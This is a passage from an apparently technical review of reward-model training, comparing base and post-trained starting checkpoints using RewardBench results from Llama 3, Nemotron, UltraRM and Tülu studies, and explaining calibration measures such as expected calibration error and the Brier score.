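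More recent projects still rely on chat models, in several ways. In August 2026, *RRC* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as starting checkpoints for both generative and discriminative reward models, and also used the 8B checkpoint for the policy. *CE-RM* (2026) had Qwen3-Max write sets of criteria and evaluate answers against them, then used these evaluations for the cold start. A reward model trained this way can pick up standards from the chat model that produced its training data, whatever checkpoint it started from. Some developers skip reward model training. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes Atom-Searcher, which uses an unmodified Qwen3-30B-A3B to score an AI agent's steps.

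*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) started from a base model but turned it into an SFT model before using it to judge answers. The training data combined human-written instructions and answers with example evaluations that gave reasons and a score out of 5. According to the paper, the instruction data alone would have been enough to make the model a usable judge, and the evaluation examples made it a better one.

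## Starting from the pretrained base model

In 2024, Meta and Nvidia each built a leading reward model from a pretrained base model, although both also had chat models they could have used. Neither company explained its choice. UltraRM, an open reward model from 2023, also started from a base model, with no reason given. The case for starting from a base model therefore rests mostly on how developers used these reward models and how well some of them worked.

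### Llama 3

Meta trained the Llama 3 reward model "on top of the pre-trained checkpoint", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It then used the reward model to help make the SFT data through best-of-N sampling, typically with 10 to 30 answers per prompt from its latest chat model. Next, it ran SFT and then DPO. Meta ran this cycle six times, collecting new preference data each time.

This order suggests a practical reason for starting from the base model. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's SFT models on human demonstrations, so it could train them before the reward model. Meta used the reward model to select many of the SFT examples, so it had to train each round's reward model before that round's SFT model. After the first round, Meta could have started from the previous round's chat model, but the paper mentions only the pretrained checkpoint.

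Meta also lost little by starting its reward model from a checkpoint without post-training. It tried PPO but chose DPO, which needed less compute and performed better, so the reward model only had to rank answers and filter data, not provide a value model's starting weights. The reward model still shared its pretraining with the chat model, so it should have had most of the knowledge that Meta wanted the two models to share in Llama 2.

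The preference data came from annotators who talked with the models and compared two answers at each turn. They rated the strength of each preference on a four-level scale, and Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. For some prompts, annotators also improved the winning answer, which gave three ranked answers instead of two. About 82% of the comparisons were general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. It didn't publish the total number of comparisons.

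### Nemotron and HelpSteer2

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model built on Nemotron-4-340B-Base. Its head scores helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of the five scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data and a second reward model, built the same way from the Llama 3 70B base model.

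The dataset is small, with 10,681 prompts and two answers to each. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on each of the five qualities. Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of the annotations, partly to remove ratings on which people disagreed. Each pair of answers has ten ratings in the final data, whereas an ordinary preference pair records only one choice. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra detail helps the model separate quality from length, because verbosity has its own score.

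In June 2024, the 340B model led RewardBench with 92.0%, and the 70B model scored 88.8%. Nvidia credits the strength of the base model, the quality of the data and the training method. It reports no version that started from a chat model.

The term "base" also needs some qualification here, because the 340B model had seen something like SFT data before reward-model training began. Nvidia pretrained it on 9 trillion tokens, and the last trillion included a small number of question-and-answer examples meant to improve its answers.

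Nvidia's later regression model, which was also trained on HelpSteer2 ratings but started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored about 4 points higher than the reward model trained from the Llama 3 70B base. Some of that gain may have come from the newer Llama version.

### UltraRM and Anthropic's preference models

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, trained UltraRM from "LLaMA2-13B". They describe Llama-2-13B-Chat as trained from LLaMA2-13B, so LLaMA2-13B must be the base model. Of the 749,702 training pairs, 340,025 came from GPT-4's ratings and the rest from existing datasets: 198,556 from Stanford's collection of online community preferences, 118,263 from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 92,858 from OpenAI's summarization project.

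In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained base models of up to 52 billion parameters first on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on crowdworkers' comparisons, of which it collected about 160,000. The extra first stage came from Anthropic's earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where its stated purpose was to get more out of small amounts of expensive human feedback.

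### The case for a base model

None of these developers argues that a base model might have broad knowledge that post-training narrows. Nvidia's praise for its base model is a reason to use a strong model, not to avoid post-training. Ahrabian and colleagues come closer when they suggest that preference training slightly damages other abilities. But they use this to explain why the later Tülu 3 checkpoints gave less accurate reward models than the SFT checkpoint, so it is an argument for stopping at SFT.

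It isn't clear that post-training narrows a large model much. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made small models worse at standard language tests but left their 13B and 52B models as good or better. A 13B chat model's average score on a set of question-answering tests rose from 63.3% to 64.3% after PPO with UltraRM.

A second possible advantage is that a base model has no built-in assistant style. A chat model already favours certain kinds of answers, perhaps polite or heavily formatted ones. If the developer wants something else, some of the preference data has to go toward undoing that tendency.

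Anthropic's 2021 experiments offer some indirect support for this idea. The researchers trained models on web comparisons in two ways. Some models were trained to score the better text above the worse one. Others were trained with labels, to score the better text higher when it was labelled "good" than when it was labelled "bad", and the worse text higher when it was labelled "bad". The models trained with labels did better when later fine-tuned on other preferences, by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers think training without labels taught the models a fixed ranking that they then had to unlearn.

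A chat model may have similar tendencies that reward-model training has to undo, but the comparison is loose because a chat model has never been trained to give scores. A base model isn't neutral either, since its training text is full of people's opinions.

Starting from a base model also makes it easier to judge a new dataset. *HelpSteer2* and *UltraFeedback* both set out to show that their data were good. If the researchers had started from Meta's chat models, the results would have reflected Meta's unpublished preference data as well. Neither paper gives this as a reason, but it would explain why the UltraRM researchers did not start from Llama-2-13B-Chat, which they used to write some of the answers in their dataset.

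Finally, a developer may want one reward model for several policies. A base model might seem a natural choice because it hasn't been post-trained for any particular assistant. Meta used its reward model to choose among answers from its general chat model and, for programming, a specialist coding model. Nvidia used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to score answers from Mixtral, another company's chat model. UltraRM scored answers from UltraLM-13B, a chat model built on the first Llama rather than Llama 2. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised UltraLM's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 76.5% to 91.5%.

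None of the developers says they started from a base model for this reason, and there is little sign that it helps. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models of many origins to choose among 16 answers from Tülu 3 8B SFT. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the quality of the chosen answers well (correlation 0.87), so a reward model doesn't seem to need special neutrality to choose among answers.

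*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports reinforcement learning experiments with several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies and a set of public reward models. The reward model that worked best varied by policy, so using a single reward model for every policy may be a poor choice, whichever checkpoint that model starts from.

### What the preference data has to teach

A reward model that starts from a base model has to learn the chat format during preference training. It learns the format only indirectly, because both answers in a preference pair use the same markers and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores.

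Anthropic's researchers found a partial remedy in 2021. While training the model on the web comparisons, they also trained it to predict the text of the better example in each pair, in effect mixing some SFT into preference training. This improved the results of later fine-tuning. At Meta, the format may have been a smaller problem, because the reward model's training examples put a prompt and all its answers in one sequence, in random order, a layout that would have been unfamiliar to an SFT model too.

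Refusals are probably a bigger problem. A base model's pretraining text contains many refusals, but the model hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests or to answer ones that only sound dangerous. If the preference data don't cover such cases, the reward model has little else to base its scores on.

Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 70B base model separately on four datasets, and its RewardBench scores varied considerably with the dataset.

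| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Open Assistant | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 79.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 73.9% |
| HelpSteer | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 66.1% |

All four reward models could recognize a clearly better answer in ordinary chat, but their safety scores ranged from 56.8%, not far above guessing, to 92.8%. The first HelpSteer dataset came entirely from business tasks such as summarizing documents, so the model probably had few chances to learn when to refuse. HelpSteer2 came mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The comparison may slightly favor HelpSteer2, because the researchers used the same training settings for every dataset and chose the learning rate with HelpSteer2 in mind. They also didn't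 repeat the experiment with a chat model, so it is unknown how much post-training would have helped with the weaker datasets.

UltraRM probably learned little about refusals from its preference data. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety conversations in UltraFeedback, and they took only the helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's data. Ahrabian and colleagues found that a reward model from the Llama 3.1 8B base fell behind mainly on Safety and Chat Hard. They think this is because post-training includes many examples of both kinds.

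### Whether more data makes up for the missing stages

Large developers may have been able to accept these drawbacks because they had so much preference data. If a reward model can learn the chat format and the purpose of refusals from hundreds of thousands of pairs, learning them earlier through SFT may add little. Wang and colleagues report that Meta used 10 million samples for SFT and preference training on Llama 3, although they don't know how these were divided. Anthropic's web comparisons and UltraRM's 749,702 pairs also fit this explanation. Meta dropped the margin term from Llama 2's loss because it helped less as the data grew, and a better starting checkpoint could also help less with more data.

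Nvidia's models are an exception, because they did very well with only about 10,000 pairs. The models were large, and the ratings in their training data were unusually detailed and carefully checked, which may have made up for the small number of pairs. The quality of the data evidently matters as well as the amount, because the same base model scored 15 points lower when trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset than on Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which is roughly a tenth the size.

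None of these developers tested whether more data closes the gap, for example by training reward models from a base model and an SFT model on the same sets of 10,000, 100,000 and a million pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues used the same small dataset for every model and acknowledge that larger ones might give different results. Malik and colleagues still found a gap with about 350,000 pairs, but they didn't train reward models from base models on any smaller amount, so their results can't show whether the gap was shrinking.

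## How much post-training raises accuracy

Two studies from 2025 each trained reward models on the same data, starting from a base model and from several post-trained versions of it. Every post-trained version gave a more accurate reward model than the base. Ahrabian and colleagues found gains of 7 to 11 percentage points on RewardBench, and Malik and colleagues found gains of 3 to 8 points on RewardBench 2. Both findings conflict with the report by Ouyang and colleagues of "similar results" from base and SFT models. Ahrabian and colleagues also found that DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT made the checkpoint a worse starting point, while Malik and colleagues found that these later stages made almost no difference when they used all their data.

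### Results with a small dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and five models built on it: the three Tülu 3 checkpoints, Meta's Instruct model, and Hermes 3, an assistant that Nous Research trained with SFT and DPO. For this comparison, they trained regression reward models on the five HelpSteer2 ratings instead of using the Bradley-Terry loss. They trained each model for two passes over the roughly 10,000 prompts and tried ten learning rates for each starting checkpoint. They then combined the five predicted ratings into one score, using the weights that ranked a separate set of validation pairs most accurately.

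| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 93.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 79.1% | 72.9% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 95.3% | 70.8% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 94.7% | 69.1% | 82.3% | 80.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 final (RLVR) | 93.3% | 65.6% | 83.5% | 78.5% | 80.2% |
| Hermes 3 | 95.5% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 74.0% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (8B) | 95.3% | 68.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 83.2% |

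The paper gives the benefit of SFT as "+15.5%". This is the relative increase in accuracy from 72.9% to 84.2%, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. The relative drop in errors is larger, at about two-fifths. The reward model trained from the base model got 27.1% of the benchmark wrong, and the one trained from the SFT model got 15.8% wrong.

Safety rose by 20.2 points and Chat Hard by 17.1, together accounting for more than 80% of the overall improvement. Chat had little room to improve because the base already scored 93.9% there. On Chat Hard, the base scored 53.7%, which is close enough to 50% that it could be due to chance.

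These mistakes appear to be real, not errors in the benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 of the questions that their ten best models most often got wrong. The majority judgment matched the benchmark's answer 98% of the time.

A larger base model can overcome the weakness in Safety and Chat Hard. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained from the Llama 3 70B base on the same ratings did much better in both sections, so the data contain enough information for a strong enough base model. Post-training may also matter less at that size. When Wang and colleagues later started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and trained on the five ratings, they gained only 3.6 points overall, even though the Llama version was also newer, compared with a gap of 10.3 points between base and Instruct at 8B.

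### Results with a larger dataset

Malik and colleagues trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on about 350,000 preference pairs, 270,000 from the Tülu 3 preference data, which GPT-4o judged, and 80,000 from the Skywork collection. They tested the same three Tülu 3 checkpoints and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and added the Llama base model and the base and Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B.

The overall score in the table includes the ties domain, where the score depends on the size of the margins as well as their direction. The last column averages the other five domains.

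| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Overall | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.0% | 36.2% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 73.3% | 38.8% | 57.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 75.2% | 38.8% | 62.8% | 86.0% | 85.5% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Tülu 3 final (RLVR) | 76.4% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 68.7% | 69.9% |
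| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3% | 44.4% | 61.7% | 89.6% | 90.7% | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | 69.9% | 36.2% | 68.3% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 68.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7% | 44.4% | 71.6% | 79.8% | 81.4% | 73.3% | 70.4% |

SFT improved the overall score by 3.3 points, much less than the 11.3 that Ahrabian and colleagues found. But the gains were in similar areas. Safety rose by 7.1 points and focus by 5.7, while mathematics fell by 3.3. Malik and colleagues designed the focus domain as an improvement on Chat Hard, so both studies suggest that SFT mainly improves a Llama reward model's accuracy in judging when to prefer a refusal and whether an answer addresses the request.

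Among the Llama checkpoints, Meta's Instruct model produced the best reward model, which scored 7.9 points higher than the one trained from the base. For Qwen, starting from the Instruct model instead of the base raised the score by 5.1 points. About half of each gain (about 3.7 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen) came from Ties, a domain with 102 prompts that counts for a sixth of the overall score. Averaged over the other domains, the gains were 5.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Qwen.

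The pattern of gains was also different for Qwen. The reward model trained from its Instruct model scored 3.3 points lower on safety than the one trained from its base model, and only slightly higher on focus. It gained more in precise instruction following (8.2 points), factuality (4.8) and mathematics (3.3). Post-training doesn't always improve a reward model's judgment of refusals, and the content of a company's post-training probably determines what its chat model contributes.

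Malik and colleagues similarly conclude that abilities learned in post-training carry over to the reward model. One of their examples is the fall in safety from 89.8% with the Tülu SFT checkpoint to 86.0% with the DPO checkpoint, which they say matches the abilities of the Tülu models themselves. But this fall appeared only when they trained on the Tülu and Skywork pairs together. With the Tülu pairs alone, safety was 81.1% from SFT, 81.3% from DPO and 81.8% from the final model. With the Skywork pairs alone, it was 88.0%, 90.4% and 89.3%. If the reward model had inherited a weakness in safety from the DPO checkpoint, the fall should also have appeared with each dataset alone.

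### Whether the stages after SFT do harm

Ahrabian and colleagues report that the stages after SFT reduced accuracy by 3–5% in relative terms. Compared with starting from the SFT checkpoint, the reward model's accuracy was 2.6 points lower when it started from the DPO checkpoint and 4.0 points lower when it started from the final model. In the main comparison by Malik and colleagues, starting from either of these later checkpoints raised accuracy by half a point. Both studies also include results with other data, which help to explain the disagreement.

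| Training data | Benchmark | DPO compared with SFT | Final model compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 6,766 pairs | RewardBench | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| HelpSteer2 ratings, about 10,000 prompts | RewardBench | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| Skywork, 80,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Tülu 3, 270,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Skywork and Tülu 3, 350,000 pairs | RewardBench 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

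The SFT checkpoint was the best of the three with every dataset except the largest. This fits the idea that enough preference data can make up for whatever the later stages did to a reward model's starting weights. But the trend isn't smooth, and the rows differ in more than dataset size.

The first row deserves the least weight. It comes from a separate experiment in which Ahrabian and colleagues trained models with the Bradley-Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues report that this dataset has 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. In batches of 64, one pass gives a model only about 106 updates. The regression models got about 630 and learned from five ratings of every answer. Many of the Bradley-Terry models barely learned the task. The one from Tülu SFT scored 62.1% overall and 65.4% on Chat, compared with 95.3% on Chat for its regression counterpart.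 The two later checkpoints did better on Chat but scored 41.9% and 38.6% on Chat Hard, which means they scored the attractive wrong answer above the right one more often than not. Ahrabian and colleagues found this kind of training unstable and prone to overfitting, and they didn't try it with the base model.

The Tülu pairs have a different problem because the Allen Institute had already used them to train the DPO checkpoint, from which it built the final model. Training a reward model from either checkpoint on these pairs is a bit like making extra passes through the same data, which may teach it less than new pairs would. This could explain why the SFT checkpoint did better with the Tülu pairs, but not why it also did better with the Skywork pairs.

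The choice of benchmark may also account for some of the disagreement. Malik and colleagues tested a few of their reward models on the original RewardBench as well, including two trained on the combined data, one starting from the final Tülu model and the other from the SFT checkpoint. The reward model from the final checkpoint scored slightly higher on RewardBench 2 (68.5% to 68.0%), but the one from SFT scored higher on the original RewardBench (85.9% to 83.7%). They had different learning rates and numbers of passes, so this isn't a clean test of the starting checkpoint. Still, the result on the original RewardBench is in the same direction as Ahrabian and colleagues' result, even with 350,000 pairs.

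Such a difference is plausible because the benchmarks test different things. Programming makes up half of RewardBench's Reasoning section, while RewardBench 2 has no programming domain. It has a factuality domain instead, where the score rose from 73.3% with the SFT checkpoint to 76.4% with the final one.

Reasoning accounts for nearly half of the fall that Ahrabian and colleagues found between the SFT and final checkpoints. This surprised them because the last stage of Tülu 3 trains the model on mathematics. They point out that only 31% of the Reasoning pairs are mathematical, but this explains less than it seems to, because RewardBench normally gives mathematics and programming equal weight.

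Their Reasoning scores also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to the starting checkpoint. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 59.3%, compared with 70.2% for the 1B version. Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored 57.0%, almost 27 points below the smaller Phi-3-mini. Given differences this large, a 7-point fall between two Tülu checkpoints could be due to chance variation in training. The limited number of questions is a smaller source of error. It gives the difference between two overall scores a standard error of roughly one point.

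Malik and colleagues' numbers have a further source of error. They trained 120 reward models and, for each combination of starting checkpoint and data, reported the run that scored highest on RewardBench 2 itself. With Tülu SFT as the starting checkpoint and the Tülu pairs as data, scores ranged from 49.8% to 63.5% across the nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes. Even runs with the same listed settings differed by about a point: two from Tülu SFT scored 60.0% and 59.1%, and two from Llama Instruct scored 72.9% and 71.9%.

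Choosing the best run inflates the score, and more runs inflate it more. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of five will be about 0.9 points above their average. Malik and colleagues did most of their early searching with the SFT checkpoint, so any bias between the Tülu checkpoints probably favoured SFT. DPO's half-point lead is still too small to mean much, and it is safest to treat the three checkpoints as tied on the combined data. The 3.3-point gap between the base and SFT is more believable, especially as the researchers also searched for good settings for the base. The 7.9-point gap between the base and Instruct is far too large to be explained by choosing the best run.

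Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had been through several rounds of DPO, yet it came within a point of Tülu SFT in Ahrabian and colleagues' comparison and beat it by 4.6 points in Malik and colleagues', so preference training can't be harmful in general. At 70B, the Instruct model led Tülu SFT by 76.1% to 72.2%. The 8B Instruct model, at 72.8%, also did slightly better than the 70B Tülu SFT model, although Malik and colleagues tried fewer settings at the larger size. The choice between Meta's post-training and the Allen Institute's evidently mattered more than which stage of Tülu training the reward model started from.

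All the evidence that later stages do harm comes from one sequence of checkpoints. For a developer with only a few thousand preference pairs, it is a reason to include an SFT checkpoint among the candidates if one is available, but not a good reason to reject a strong chat model.

### Training stage compared with model family

The stage comparison was a small part of Ahrabian and colleagues' study. They mainly asked whether developers should rely so heavily on Llama. In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 models on the RewardBench leaderboard started from some Llama 3 model. The researchers used the same data to train reward models from 40 post-trained models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, which they divided into three size groups. The table compares the Llama model in each group with the best alternative.

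| Size | Training method | Llama Instruct model | Best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Regression | 67.8% (1B) | 78.6% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Bradley-Terry | 55.6% (1B) | 69.9% (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Regression | 77.7% (3B) | 80.8% (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| 3B to 6B | Bradley-Terry | 56.9% (3B) | 70.5% (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| Over 6B | Regression | 83.2% (8B) | 88.1% (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |
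| Over 6B | Bradley-Terry | 68.7% (8B) | 76.1% (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 7.4 |

The paper describes these gains as relative increases of 3% to 14%, but they match the percentage-point differences in its full results. The 14% therefore isn't directly comparable to the 15.5% for SFT. As a relative change, the largest gain would be about 26%.

The gains of around 14 points are also less impressive than they look, because they come from Bradley-Terry training on the small preference dataset, where the two small Llama models scored only a little better than guessing. With the richer HelpSteer2 ratings, the 3B Llama model was 3.1 points behind the best alternative. For models of about 8B, switching from Llama to the best alternative added 4.9 points with regression, about half the 10.3-point gap between the Llama base and Llama Instruct.

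Scores vary more widely between families. Among the models over 6B, regression scores ranged from 72.2% for Yi-6B-Chat to 88.1% for Gemma 2 9B. Yi-6B-Chat and Phi-3-small scored slightly lower than the Llama 3.1 8B *base* model, so a chat model from a weak family may be no better than a base model from a strong one.

Accuracy also varies between generations of the same model family. Qwen's 7B chat models scored 75.2% for version 1.5, 81.0% for version 2 and 86.5% for version 2.5. The 11.3-point gain equals the gain from SFT in the Tülu comparison. Alibaba changed both pretraining and post-training between versions, so it is impossible to know how much each contributed.

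Malik and colleagues' results show that the ranking of model families can depend on the preference data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct by 69.4% to 63.7% with the Tülu pairs alone, and by 70.5% to 64.5% with the Skywork pairs alone. With both sets, Qwen led by half a point, but only because of the ties domain.

Very large amounts of preference data don't remove these differences. Liu and colleagues trained their second Skywork series on 26 million preference pairs, about 75 times as many as Malik and colleagues used, starting from both Llama and Qwen models. On RewardBench 2, the reward model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 84.1% and the one from Qwen3 8B scored 78.4%. The largest gap was in precise instruction following, where they scored 66.3% and 50.0%. It therefore seems unlikely that a developer could collect enough data to make the starting checkpoint irrelevant.

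### Qwen's advantage in mathematics

The model family mattered more than the training stage most clearly in mathematics. In Malik and colleagues' main comparison, the reward model from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% in mathematics, 10 points more than the one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also beat the one from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9%, but by only three of the 183 prompts.

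Qwen had much of its advantage before post-training. The Qwen base scored 68.3%, higher than any of the 8B Llama and Tülu models trained on the same pairs, and post-training added 3.3 points. In the Llama family, the base scored 61.2% and the post-trained checkpoints scored between 57.9% and 62.8%, with no clear benefit from any stage. Consistent with this, Ahrabian and colleagues found that with regression training, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct scored 84.8% on Reasoning, about the same as the five times larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

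The preference data still affect accuracy. Qwen's mathematics score was 71.6% with the Skywork pairs but 64.5% with the Tülu pairs. In Liu and colleagues' second series, the Llama and Qwen3 models were almost equal in mathematics, at 77.6% and 77.0%. Either the much larger dataset allowed Llama to catch up, or Qwen3 was a less suitable starting point than Qwen 2.5.

### Newer chat models and extra preference training

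*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation. It compares starting checkpoints for a 72B reward model used to train reasoning models, training each candidate with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 82,000 pairs and testing it on RewardBench.

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 92.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 93.6% |
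| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 95.2% |
| WorldPM 72B | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, non-thinking mode | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking mode | 46.4% |

Qwen3 is a newer model that can either reason at length before answering ("thinking" mode) or answer directly. In non-thinking mode, the 14B version produced a slightly worse reward model than Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is half its size. The researchers think this is because Qwen3's post-training focused on mathematics and programming more than on general human preferences. If they are right, more post-training can make a model a worse starting point for a reward model when that training targets something other than those preferences.

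The failure is worse in thinking mode, where the score is below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspected that their preference data didn't suit this mode, and switching to non-thinking mode raised the score by 45 points. The differences between training stages in both 2025 studies are much smaller. A starting checkpoint may therefore score poorly because it doesn't suit the way the data present the conversation, and a developer should rule this out before rejecting the checkpoint.

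WorldPM further trained a Qwen 2.5 72B model on about 15 million preference pairs to make it a good starting point for reward models. When this model and the ordinary Instruct model were then trained on 82,000 pairs, it led early, but the Instruct model caught up and finished about a point higher. This supports the idea that some differences between starting checkpoints matter mainly when data are scarce.

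The amount and quality of the data also had a large effect on the final scores. With the same loss, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 92.0% in *Nemotron-Cascade* and 76.1% in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment with 6,766 pairs. That gap of almost 16 points is larger than any they found between base and post-trained models. However, *Nemotron-Cascade* doesn't test a base model, so it doesn't show whether one would also have caught up.

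### Predicting which model will work best

Trying many starting checkpoints takes a lot of compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 4,500 GPU-hours for their experiments, even with small models and a small dataset. They therefore examined whether a developer could choose a starting model based on its published scores on 33 common benchmarks, its size and its number of pretraining tokens.

Several benchmarks had correlations of 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy. The highest was for ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, using examples that people wrote to fool language models. Some of this correlation is expected, because the 40 models range from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters and larger models tend to be better at most things. The models are also not independent, since 11 are versions of Qwen.

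A developer mainly needs to identify the best few candidates, and a high overall correlation doesn't guarantee that. Ahrabian and colleagues measured this with what they call coverage. For a given number *k*, it is the share of the *k* best reward-model starting points that are also among the *k* best models on the benchmark:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of models in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

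They kept only benchmarks with a coverage of at least 0.4 for the top five and 0.7 for the top ten. A benchmark could pass with only two of the five best starting models in its own top five, but most benchmarks failed.

The researchers got better results by combining benchmarks in a regression that dropped those that added little. It kept the number of parameters and four benchmarks: two programming tests (MBPP+ and HumanEval+), ToxiGen for recognising toxic text, and IFEval for following precise instructions. This raised coverage for the top five to ten models by 18% on average, compared with the best single benchmark. They fitted the final formula to all 40 models, though, so it may do less well on new ones.

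The formula's predictions were off by 3.2 points on average. Adding estimates of what text each model had seen in pretraining reduced the error to 1.7 points, which suggests that two chat models with similar test scores can still differ as starting points because of their pretraining. The researchers based these estimates on the probability each model assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books. Either error is small enough for a developer to rule out weak candidates, but about as large as the differences between the Tülu checkpoints. The developer would still have to train reward models from the best few to choose between them.

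## Calibration and the size of reward margins

Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way have identical accuracy, but they can imply very different probabilities that the higher-scoring answer is better. If a developer multiplies all of a model's scores by three, no ranking changes, but a margin of 1 becomes a margin of 3, and that probability rises from 73% to 95%. If the model is right on 73% of such pairs, it was well calibrated before the change and is overconfident after it.

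### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester converts each margin into a probability and sorts the pairs into bins, so that pairs with similar probabilities are together. In each bin *b*, the tester compares the average probability (conf) with the share of pairs the model ranks correctly (acc). ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

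$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Suppose model A gives 60 pairs a margin of 0.5 and 40 pairs a margin of 2, and model B's scores are three times model A's.

| Pairs | Ranked correctly | Probability implied by A | Probability implied by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| 40 | 85% | 88% | Nearly 100% |

Both models have an accuracy of 73%. Model A is off by 3 points in each bin, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 3 points. Model B is off by 17 points in one bin and 15 in the other, so its ECE, which weights the bins by size, is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 15, or about 16 points.

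Dividing all of B's scores by three would remove the difference. This fix, called temperature scaling, needs only a set of labelled pairs to find the right divisor, and it doesn't change the rankings. It can't help much if a model is overconfident about some kinds of answers and underconfident about others.

A low ECE doesn't prove that a reward model is useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always giving its average accuracy as the probability. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, counts each preference pair in both orders when calculating ECE. With both orders counted, a model that gave every answer the same score would also have an ECE of zero, because it would always give the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the first answer is preferred in exactly half of the ordered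 comparisons.

The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The model that gives every answer the same score has a Brier score of 0.25, model B has 0.21 and model A has 0.19.

### When the size of a margin matters

Best-of-N sampling with a single reward model uses only the order of the scores, so calibration makes no difference. It matters when a developer averages the scores of several reward models. Suppose one model scores the first of two answers 1 point higher, and another scores the second 3 points higher. On average, the second answer scores 1 point higher. If the second model's margins are three times too large, its margin should also have been 1 point, and the two answers should have tied.

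Arbitrary offsets can also distort uncertainty estimates. Some of the methods in *RewardUQ* train several reward heads and measure uncertainty by the spread of their scores. Because adding a constant to all of a head's scores doesn't change the training loss, one head might give scores around 5 and another around −5 even if they rank every answer alike. The spread would then look like serious disagreement. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head's scores centred near zero.

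Scale also matters in reinforcement learning, where the policy's reward is the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Tripling the scores has the same effect on the best achievable policy as cutting the penalty's weight to a third, so the policy can drift further. A developer can correct for a uniform change by adjusting the weight or rescaling the scores. That won't work if the reward model is overconfident only about, say, long answers, because training will still push the policy too hard toward them. Even when the scores are well calibrated, how widely they vary affects how fast the policy learns.

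*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a developer who needs a probability for a single answer, for example to block unsafe answers, has to add a calibration step.

### The worry about chat models

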